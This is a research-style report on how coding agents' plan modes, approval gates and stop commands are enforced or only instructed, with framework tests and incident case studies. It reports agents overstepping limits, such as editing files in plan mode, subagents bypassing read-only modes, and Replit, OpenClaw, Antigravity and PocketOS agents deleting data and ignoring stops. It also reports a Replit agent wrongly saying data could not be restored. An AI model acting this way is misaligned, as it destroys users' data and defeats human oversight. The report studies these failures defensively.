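An instructed restriction is only text telling the model not to take an action, so if the model makes the tool call anyway, the action goes ahead. With an enforced restriction, the harness or sandbox blocks the action whatever the model tries to do. Plan mode can work either way, depending on the product, its version and how the user started the session, and the label on the screen may be the same for both.

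### The plan-mode reminder

When a user switches Claude Code to plan mode, the harness adds a message to the conversation that includes the words "you MUST NOT make any edits" (Armin Ronacher, *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, stays the same. The harness keeps adding reminders as the conversation continues.

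Ronacher had expected the harness to make the tools read-only, but found the editing tool still available in plan mode. The agent apparently uses that tool to write its plan to a file. A harness that enforces plan mode therefore has to check which file each call would change, because removing the tool would also stop the agent from writing its plan.

Suppose a user in plan mode asks why a login test is failing, and the agent finds a one-line mistake in the code. If the harness enforces plan mode, any attempt to edit the line fails, and the agent can put the fix in its plan. If plan mode is only an instruction, the same edit succeeds, so the file stays unchanged only if the model follows the instruction instead of making the obvious fix.

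### What Claude Code has enforced

In December 2025, Ronacher found nothing except these instructions holding the agent back. *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, an undated article by the pseudonymous developer eyesofish, reaches the same conclusion from the program's source code. As a test, eyesofish told the agent in plan mode to forget the ban on edits and add "Hello World!" to a file, and the agent did so immediately. This shows that the harness let the edit through, but it doesn't show the model disobeying anyone, since the user had asked for the edit.

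Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 describes a stricter plan mode, in which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. This block doesn't apply in sessions where bypass mode is available, so there the restriction exists only in the agent's instructions.

That exception may explain much of the conflict. The key cycle that eyesofish describes includes bypass mode, which appears only for users who have enabled it. Ronacher habitually used bypass mode, informally called "YOLO mode". Both may have been seeing how plan mode works in sessions with bypass mode enabled.

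It can't explain everything, because eyesofish also writes that the permission code never treats plan mode differently from manual mode. Even if that is right, an edit in a session without bypass should still trigger manual mode's approval prompt. The user would lose the firm block on edits but could probably still refuse them.

Anthropic has also changed plan mode since those analyses. *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that version 2.1.212, released on 16 July 2026, fixed a fault that let plan mode run file-modifying commands without authorization. The September documentation could therefore be accurate even if the earlier analyses were right about the versions they examined.

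The bypass exception matters most to people who normally work in bypass mode. If they switch to plan mode, probably to be more careful for a while, only the instruction restricts the agent.

### Edits during plan mode in Cursor and Copilot

Some of the best-documented cases involve Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because its staff answer bug reports on a public forum. In November 2025, a user of version 2.0.77 complained that the agent had carried out a plan it was only supposed to write. Staff replied in the forum thread *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it* that this was a known bug.

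A month later, a user of version 2.2.23 reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had changed several files, essentially completing the plan before the user had reviewed it. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a staff member called this "a bug on our side with model-specific behavior" and suggested switching to a Claude or GPT model. Switching models would have made no difference if the harness had been blocking edits, so the advice suggests that this version relied at least partly on the model to follow its instructions.

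Another December report, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, describes an agent that tried to install software packages and then to delete lines from a deployed file. Reminders that plan mode was active had appeared just before. The user cancelled the installation, and the deletion failed because it needed an administrator's password, an enforced restriction unrelated to plan mode.

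Cursor's staff confirmed that plan mode's limits did not always apply correctly, but they did not confirm the cause. The agent wrote most of the report, and its explanation that it became "solution-focused" is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour even when that account is wrong.

The user later saw the label change from "Plan" to "Agent" without touching it, and came to a different explanation. If the harness had switched modes, it was allowing the edits, and the fault was an indirect mode change. In a similar report, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user described deleted files and almost 50 unwanted new ones.

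The wording of Cursor's reminder, which the December report reproduces, may be part of the problem. The reminder forbade edits but also told the model to go ahead if the user wanted the plan carried out. The model therefore had to judge from ordinary conversation whether the user had lifted the restriction. In March 2026, a user of version 2.6.11 wanted the agent to update the plan, but the agent carried it out instead, according to *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*. Requiring the user to press a button makes this mistake much less likely.

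Staff confirmed the problem again that month in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, replying to Carlos_Pineiro, who was using version 2.6.19. They advised starting a new chat when entering plan mode because the restriction was more reliable early in a session. They gave Panos similar advice in *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, explaining that a long earlier conversation made the model more likely to start making changes again. This particularly affects users who switch modes within one task, since they usually enter plan mode after a long conversation. Staff later told Carlos_Pineiro that an update had fixed the fault.

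Users of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, have described similar cases. With version 0.0.411, a user in plan mode asked whether an application's logs were reaching their destination and what needed to be done. The agent found a bug, left plan mode without telling the user, and changed the code. The change reached the project's main branch before the user noticed. The fix was technically sound, but the user had wanted only an analysis.

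A second Copilot case, with version 0.0.416, is less clear. The user answered the agent's plan with "Implement the new feature", and the agent implemented it. Its instructions were to suggest leaving plan mode first, but the user had explicitly asked for the work. Both cases rest on the users' own accounts.

The user may be mistaken about the mode even when the agent is not, as when the agent ignores an accurate reminder. Someone who believes that plan mode blocks edits can reasonably ask broad questions about production code, but doing so is risky if nothing actually blocks the edits.

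These reports establish that such edits happen, but not how often. Nobody has counted the plan-mode sessions without an unwanted edit, and one Cursor user filed three reports within two days.

### Subagents outside the restriction

A harness can block the main agent's edits but still let a subagent write files. Johnson's *Critical Bug* describes a test of Claude Code 1.0.71 on 8 August 2025. Plan mode blocked the main agent's direct edits, but a subagent for writing documentation created a 13-kilobyte file without any warning. The suggested cause was that the subagent didn't inherit the main session's mode.

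This account is a repost of a bug report on an unrelated website and includes no reply from Anthropic, so the fault still needs to be confirmed. If the account is accurate, Claude Code was enforcing plan mode for direct edits four months before Ronacher found no enforcement.

Anthropic's current design would close most of this gap. Anthropic says that in plan mode, Claude Code delegates research to a subagent that cannot use the tools for writing and editing files. Tech Dev Notes, an independent record of Claude Code releases, lists a change that makes subagents follow the main session's mode, even if the agent requests a different one.

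A Cursor user described the same kind of gap in Ask mode, a read-only mode that staff had recommended as a safe alternative to plan mode. According to *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, the main agent started a subagent to run commands on a local database and stopped only because the user intervened.

### The Replit database

Some users set limits in conversation that no permission mode enforces. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. By his account, it then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

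The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development database could ignore a freeze without destroying customers' records. Masad also promised a mode for planning without changing code.

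### The OpenClaw inbox

Seven months later, an agent lost a similar instruction during a task, according to its user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. TechBriefly reported that it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

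The main inbox was much larger and triggered context compaction, which replaces older parts of the agent's conversation history with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction at this point. It began deleting emails in bulk, including everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

Screenshots that Yue posted on 23 February show her trying to stop the agent by message (Willison, 2026). At 6:00 pm, she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

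Yue's own explanation is compaction, which fits the timing. It would also explain why the problem never appeared in the test inbox, since a small inbox might never fill the model's context. But without a copy of the summary, nobody else can check whether it omitted the instruction or the model received the instruction and didn't follow it. Compaction can't explain why the later messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. Stop requests can arrive too late for other reasons, such as when a command is already running.

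If Yue is right, the effective mode changed without anyone touching a setting, because the text the model was working from no longer mentioned waiting for her. She still believed the agent would wait, and the harness had no permission mode to make it do so.

Afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and saved a rule in its memory against making bulk changes to email without approval. A saved rule is less likely to disappear than a sentence in a long conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it.

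### Why a stored rule survives compaction

After compaction, the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. A restriction typed once at the start, like Yue's, is a tiny part of the oldest text. Plan-mode reminders should be safer, because the harness keeps adding them.

A deny rule is stored in a settings file, outside the conversation. The harness checks each tool call against the rule before running it, so the rule works even if the model has never read it.

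In Claude Code's auto mode, the permission classifier also enforces limits the user states in chat. It rereads the conversation for each check, so compaction can remove a limit for both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

Compaction can also happen while the user is away. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a feature to its VS Code extension and desktop app that summarises idle conversations longer than 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Code may then continue from the summary when the user next writes. The user would see the same mode label even if the summary had left out a restriction they set earlier.

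Stored rules are less flexible than instructions. The instruction "Wait until I review before deploying" stops applying once the user finishes the review, but a deny rule for a deployment command blocks it until somebody removes the rule. An ask rule comes closer to the instruction because it lets the user decide each time. A rule also covers only the actions it names, so an agent might find another command that does the same thing.

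A few broader settings need less foresight. The same October release added an option that, in every mode, stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the working directories. The option names only those tools, so it may not stop shell commands from doing so. In Copilot CLI, starting a session with `--deny-tool` prevents the model from using a named tool at all, according to GitHub's *Allowing tools*. For an analysis-only session, a user could choose plan mode and also deny the tools that change files.

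### Security rules that no setting can enforce

Developers often put lasting limits in an instruction file, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the harness gives to the model in every session. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found from 481 public examples that most of the security rules in these files have no equivalent among Claude Code's built-in settings.

Yan collected lines containing words such as "never" or "must", then used a language model to pick out 870 security rules and check whether each had a matching control. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition and who could approve an exception, without also blocking many safe actions. The model found matches for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample and settled their disagreements, which lowered the estimate to 4.4%.

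The lower figure is stricter because many rules contain a condition that a setting can't express. A deny rule can block the command named in "do not run rails credentials". But no built-in setting reads the contents of a commit (a saved set of changes), so none can enforce "never commit secrets". A rule that blocks merging also can't enforce "never merge to main, only the user does that" unless it can detect who decided to merge.

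A developer can't easily tell these cases apart while writing, because both kinds of rule are ordinary sentences and Claude Code doesn't mark which ones it can enforce. Strong wording isn't a reliable sign either. The language model found a matching control for 23% of the security rules whose first rule word was "never", and for 19% of those with "do not".

A rule without a matching setting may still be enforced in another way. Yan didn't count custom scripts or checks that a team runs elsewhere, and Claude Code's permission classifier also reads CLAUDE.md in auto mode. The collection method also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full. Still, most of the rules it found need either extra code or a model's judgment, so telling developers to turn every rule into a setting would not solve the problem.

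### How often agents follow instruction files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured whether agents follow these files. They used a language model to extract instructions from 621 versions of such files and to write a script for each instruction to check whether a commit complied. They then ran the scripts on real commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made later.

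Of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all. If that pattern is real, an agent that ignores an instruction once is likely to ignore it again, so a developer could learn a lot by checking each important instruction a few times at the start of a project.

There is little evidence for each individual instruction, however. Half of them had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so their result could only be "always" or "never". When Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

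The scripts are a more serious problem, because only 71.3% of the 94 that a researcher checked by hand measured the instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the file as a strict requirement, which would record some instructions as broken when the agent had followed them. Other scripts tended to report compliance when they found nothing relevant, which would overstate compliance. The 37.3% is therefore a rough estimate, and some of it probably reflects errors in the scripts.

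Most of the instructions were about how to write code, and only 18 were about security. A commit also can't show whether an agent asked before deleting something or ran a forbidden command that left no trace in the code. The study is good evidence that agents don't reliably follow everything in an instruction file, but it doesn't measure how often they violate a limit such as "wait for my approval".

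## Actions already under way when a user pauses or stops an agent

Approval prompts and stop commands are enforced restrictions, but they may reach only part of what an agent is doing. A model can request several tool calls in one message, and a command may still be running when the user presses Esc. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four things that people expect of a pause or a stop:

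- Nothing restricted happens before the user decides.
- An action the user refuses never happens.
- An approved action happens only once.
- After the software reports that it has stopped, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. An agent can therefore keep computing after a stop without breaking any of these expectations, as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

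Software makers mostly imply these guarantees rather than state them. The documentation for LangGraph, a framework that developers use to build agent harnesses, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds as if everything stops. By contrast, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which the agent continues other tasks while one action waits for approval, so that a single risky step doesn't hold up the session. This design is sensible if users know the pause covers only one action.

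### Two tool calls issued together

Suppose a developer builds an agent that needs approval to deploy software, and assumes the agent will do nothing else while it waits. A user asks the agent to release a new version and tell the customers. The model requests both actions in one message. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | Deployment | Email to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The model requests it | The model requests it in the same message |
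| 0.1 seconds | The harness shows an approval prompt | The harness starts sending the email |
| 0.5 seconds | Waits for the user | The mail server accepts the email |
| 20 seconds | The user refuses | Nothing is left to stop |
| Result | The deployment never happens | Customers read about a version they can't get |

The refusal prevents the deployment, but it can't recall the email. Answering faster wouldn't have helped, because in the frameworks Khan tested, the second action finishes within the same processing step that produces the prompt, before the program can pass on any answer. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted refusal.

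Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has three options. It can hold back every action in the step until the user decides, which gives up the speed of working in parallel. It can let some actions through during the pause. Or it can check each action against the user's decision just before the action takes effect. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that avoids the problem by running tool calls in parallel only after they pass permission checks and confirmation.

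### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that each triggered a pause, refusal, cancellation or timeout and recorded when and how many times an action took effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The programs contained no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks' code and other people can repeat the tests exactly.

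| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An earlier action ran again on resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
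| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before acting failed the pause test. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test.

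Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions that LangGraph had scheduled alongside the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the gate ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later step. LangGraph therefore stops only after it finishes the current step. A developer can get a reliable pause by placing each sensitive action after its own gate. This is harder when a model chooses the actions, because the developer doesn't know in advance which ones it will request together.

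The tests cover versions available by July 2026, and later versions may behave differently. Khan tested frameworks for building agents, not finished products such as Claude Code or Codex.

When approvals run in parallel, an approved action can also fail to run. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit could lose an approved action when a user answered several requests. The user might then believe that the agent had carried out the action.

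### Actions that repeat or outlast a stop

LangGraph resumes after an approval by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step charges a customer's card and then asks whether to ship the order, approving the shipment charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation warns developers about this. Developers can avoid the second charge by charging the card in a separate, earlier step, because LangGraph didn't repeat completed steps in Khan's random workflows. Three other frameworks save the completed work and don't repeat it.

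Whether cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt some tools while they wait, but it can't interrupt one that runs on a separate thread. In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread completed its action after the program reported the cancellation. Khan also tested interruptible tools in three of these frameworks, and cancellation worked in all three. In LangGraph.js, even the equivalent of an interruptible tool finished its action. A user who presses "stop" can't tell which kind of tool is running.

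The frameworks differ most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit of their own for a run, so Khan added one from outside. With both, the action took effect after the program reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let a developer put a time limit on a tool that the SDK can't interrupt. This is the safest of the three behaviours, because the developer discovers the problem while writing the program.

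In Khan's tests, Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows, solved only the problem of repeated actions. Another action still ran while an approval was pending, and work could still finish after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation states that a running task has to cooperate with cancellation.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes similar faults in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi developed. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials. Crewroom also reported that another command had timed out after three seconds, but that command finished too. Both faults appeared when Crewroom ran a single request without its usual window.

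A false report of this kind can make an action happen twice, because a model that reads "aborted before completion" may reasonably run the command again. Joshi recommends giving the model one message for an action that never started and another for an action that didn't finish.

Joshi also warns about prompts left on the screen after a stop, because a late click on "Allow" can still run the action. A stop should therefore withdraw every open prompt. Joshi advises checking for a stop before each tool call and each model request, since a harness that checks only once per step can let another tool start after the stop.

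Attempts to stop an agent also fail outside tests. Besides the OpenClaw inbox, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose bot sent technicians to jobs by mistake. The bot kept sending them while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it later couldn't undo the trips already made.

The EU's AI Act describes a stop procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines such rules, stopping the model from answering requests does not stop the surrounding program or the tool calls it has issued. A button that only stops the model may therefore leave actions unfinished or still under way.

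Stopping one agent may also fail to stop others that have used its output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart-home service where a planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. Blocking the planner's output after the assistant had read the schedule made no difference, and the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands to the lamp. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented those commands but also shut down the assistant.

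Cancelling queued actions wouldn't have helped much either. In seven other workflows, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert arrived, and the other 75 would come from work that hadn't started. Zhan and colleagues propose recording which agent has read what, so the system can trace the faulty output and block only the actions that output has influenced.

### How often models make such requests

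An action can take effect during a pause only if something starts it alongside the approval request. Khan measured how often models do this by running four models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to produce the fault, with 100 runs of each task per model. The sensitive action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Release | Runs with an action during the pause, out of 300 |
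|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 | 26 |
| `deepseek-chat` | Version not stated | 0 |

All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and two are about two years old. The overall rate of 18% is also a poor guide to how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to expose it.

The test program always put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so the action ran whenever a model requested it together with another tool call. The 215 runs therefore count how often models grouped their requests. If the program had put the action behind its own approval gate, it would have waited, as all 363 dependent actions did in the random workflows.

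In more natural tasks, models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark written by other researchers. The models often looked up several things at once, but none of the 71 sets of tool calls that included a change also included a lookup. Combining the two caused the fault in the live test. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, and Claude never did.

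This caution seems to depend on the task. Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent changes, such as deploying a new version and notifying the team. The model requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Jobs with several changes aren't unusual, since 60 of 165 reference solutions in τ-bench require at least two.

Models newer than GPT-4o can also group changes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one case built with LangChain, another agent framework, all five requested two changes in the same message. A single case can't show how common this is.

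Public bug reports provide some evidence from real use. Khan found 13 relevant reports across three projects: six about repeated actions, two about cancellation, and five about parallel approvals. None of the five describes an action taking effect while the user was deciding. The evidence for this particular fault so far comes from tests, though users might not notice it or might blame the tool.

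### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool has to ask for permission immediately before it acts. The request identifies the agent's run and includes a key, a label for that particular action. SoundGate then does the following:

- It holds an action that needs approval until the user decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that the user has rejected.
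- It refuses a second request with the same key in the same run.
- It refuses every new request from a cancelled run.

A tool left running on a separate thread may keep computing, but it can't complete its action. The agent can still read files and do other harmless work while an action waits.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested whether it blocked legitimate work. Over 20 customer-service conversations, it allowed all 20 approved changes, with a median delay of about one millisecond. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the typical delay to around 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

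Connecting the approval gate takes about 20 lines of Python. Making sure that every tool goes through it takes more work, because the developer has to find every tool in the project that can change something. Any tool they miss will act without a check.

On Linux, a developer can block tools from reaching any network address except the gate, so a tool the developer forgot to route through the gate fails with an error. Changes to local files need a separate restriction, which matters for coding agents because much of their work is editing files.

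Developers also have to choose the keys carefully. If a repeated attempt gets a new key, SoundGate treats it as a new action and may allow the same action twice. If two different payments share a key within a run, SoundGate blocks the second one. When the gate is unavailable, no protected action can run, which is safe but may stop useful work.

SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. It also treats each stage of a longer action separately. For example, a card payment may first reserve the money and later collect it. If the user approves the reservation but refuses the collection, the reservation remains until something else cancels it.

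A small experiment in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) supports checking an action at the point where it takes effect. In each test, a worker program had an action ready before the cancellation arrived. With cancellation alone, the system acknowledged the stop but still accepted the action in both tests. When a check at the destination was added, the system rejected the action in both tests. Events occurred in the same order in all four tests, so the timing of the cancellation can't explain the difference.

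### Checking authority when the action takes effect

An approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an owner approves a deployment, then withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing the deployment. The software hasn't changed, so it passes a version check, and the service deploys it without permission.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval remained usable after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In one of those five, which closely resembles a mode change, OpenClaw ran a queued action that had passed approval before the policy became stricter. Claude Code protects against a similar error by discarding pending classifier verdicts after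 certain mode changes. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they don't indicate how common the problem is across agents.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority again at the moment the action takes effect. The service that makes the change has to confirm that:

- the approval is still valid and covers this exact action;
- the facts behind the approval haven't changed;
- any work that had to come first is complete;
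- nobody has cancelled this part of the task.

A single approval has to meet all the conditions, because separate checks can accept a combination that nobody approved. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. Someone approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The version 7 approval is still valid, and another record correctly lists version 8 as current. Software that checks separately for a valid approval and the current version would allow the change, although no valid approval covers version 8.

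Santos-Grueiro tested the proposal in LangChain by changing the situation after a model had requested an action but before the action ran. LangChain carried out all 28 affected changes without the additional check and blocked all 28 with it. A more careful model couldn't have prevented these changes, because LangChain didn't call the model again before acting.

Warning the model can help if it gets another turn. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro ran 18 tasks twice each, with a different change to the situation each time. Of these 36 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 through an unauthorized change without a notice that the situation had changed, but only one with the notice. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still completed 15 this way with the notice. In 12 of those, it had requested the unauthorized change before the notice could reach it.

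Santos-Grueiro's version of the check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. However, it depends on the developer listing every fact that matters to an approval. If one is missing, the service can still carry out an unauthorized change. A list that is too broad makes the service refuse harmless changes. In the LangChain tests, for example, the rules tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read led to three or four refusals per model.

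The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, the user could withdraw the approval after the check but before the change. A developer can build this into their own database, but usually not into somebody else's email or payment service.

When one system stores the approvals and another makes the changes, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which permits one exact action, can be used only once, and expires after a set time. It remains valid until then even if the user withdraws the original approval, so an action can still take effect shortly after the user stops the agent. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but causes some legitimate actions to fail. In one test with services on two machines, about 97% of actions on separate targets finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within 300 milliseconds.

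## Whether errors are more common around mode changes

Some of the errors described so far can happen only at a mode change. After the policy became stricter, OpenClaw ran a queued action that had passed approval earlier. In Claude Code, a user who presses Shift+Tab a moment too late approves a plan by accident. One documented case is enough to show that such an error exists.

Showing that errors are more frequent around mode changes than elsewhere requires counting both errors and actions, near mode changes and away from them. If a tenth of all errors happened near mode changes, that would be worrying if only a twentieth of actions happened there, but reassuring if a fifth did.

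### What 695 incident reports record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases. They searched for known agent products, records tagged "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot", then checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They define agents broadly, so the incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents.

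They sorted the incidents into 12 failure types, and an incident can belong to more than one. They also recorded the agent's level of autonomy, which was low in 453 incidents (the user was involved at each step) and high in 242 (the agent made and carried out decisions on its own). Three of the failure types relate most closely to mode changes.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
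|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent did more, or reached further, than the user had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Insufficient control | The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | The user tried to stop the agent or bring in a person, and it didn't work | 25 | 17 | 42 |

Some of the 42 failed handoffs involved systems with no permission mode to change, although this type of error sounds the most like a mode change. In one, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. This type also includes only cases in which someone had already noticed a problem, so even if all 42 had involved a mode change, they would show that switching can fail to fix a problem but would not show that it causes one.

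Two of the researchers independently labelled a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on the autonomy level. But the level describes the user's role at the moment of failure, so an agent that had worked alone for an hour and one whose user had switched it to autonomous mode a second earlier would both count as high autonomy. The researchers used only two levels because incident reports rarely describe approval requirements in enough detail for more. Neither database records the autonomy level, whether there was a checkpoint, or how many actions the agent took after a person was last involved, so nobody can use this collection to work out which failures followed a switch.

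There were more low-autonomy incidents, but the counts don't give a rate because nobody knows how many low-autonomy interactions went well. The collection is also incomplete. When the researchers checked 280 records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in all.

### Three destructive incidents

In three of the best-known cases in the collection, an agent deleted something important. The most direct accounts of these cases show that little is usually known about which mode the agent was in.

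In November 2025, a photographer in Greece who gave his name as Tassos M was using Google's coding tool Antigravity to build a program for sorting photos. According to Windows Central, he needed to restart a server, which meant first clearing its cache of temporary files. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The command deleted the contents of the whole D: drive instead of one folder, and its `/q` option turned off Windows' own request for confirmation.

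Tassos had been using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without user input, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He accepted part of the blame. None of these accounts mentions a mode change during the session, so the mode was most likely too permissive from the start, especially for someone who isn't a developer. After the deletion, he asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything on the drive. He may have expected an approval prompt, which would make this a mode error, or he may have just been shocked.

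The nine-second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder describes the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and, to fix it, deleted a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file.

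PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data. Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so one request deleted both. The data was eventually recoverable, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*

Crane blames the token's excessive powers, the missing confirmation and the reliance on written safety rules. He doesn't say which approval setting Cursor was using or whether anyone had changed it. He mentions no approval prompt, so the command probably ran without one, but we don't know how long the agent had been in that mode.

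The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, its mistake resembles a mode error, but one about the environment rather than the permission mode. The Verge warns against relying on the agent's own account.

Accounts of the third incident conflict. In December 2025, Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), was involved in an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee, describing two outages, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

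Amazon denies that the second outage happened and attributes the first to "user error", a role with misconfigured access. A role, like a sandbox, limits only what an action can reach, so even if Amazon is right about the role, that doesn't establish which mode Kiro was in. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorization by default. If so, someone may have approved the deletion or turned the requests off beforehand.

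It isn't clear which other checks existed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes Kiro as bypassing a required two-person sign-off, but Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added after the outage.

| Incident | What made the damage possible | Approval setting | Did a mode change contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity drive | A wrong path in a delete command that ran unreviewed | Turbo mode, too permissive | No sign of one |
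| PocketOS database | An overpowered token and no confirmation at Railway | Not stated | Unknown |
| Kiro outage | A role with too much access, according to Amazon | Disputed | Unknown |

The Replit and OpenClaw incidents don't show whether errors are more common around mode changes, because both users were relying on a written instruction and neither reported changing a permission mode.

### An invented example of the missing calculation

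Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company records 1,000,000 tool calls by its coding agents. Of these, 50,000 fall within ten calls before or after a mode change. Reviewers find 300 errors in total, 30 of them in those 50,000 calls.

- Near mode changes, the rate is 30 / 50,000, or 0.60 errors per 1,000 calls.
- Elsewhere, it is 270 / 950,000, or about 0.28 per 1,000.
- The ratio between the two rates is about 2.1.

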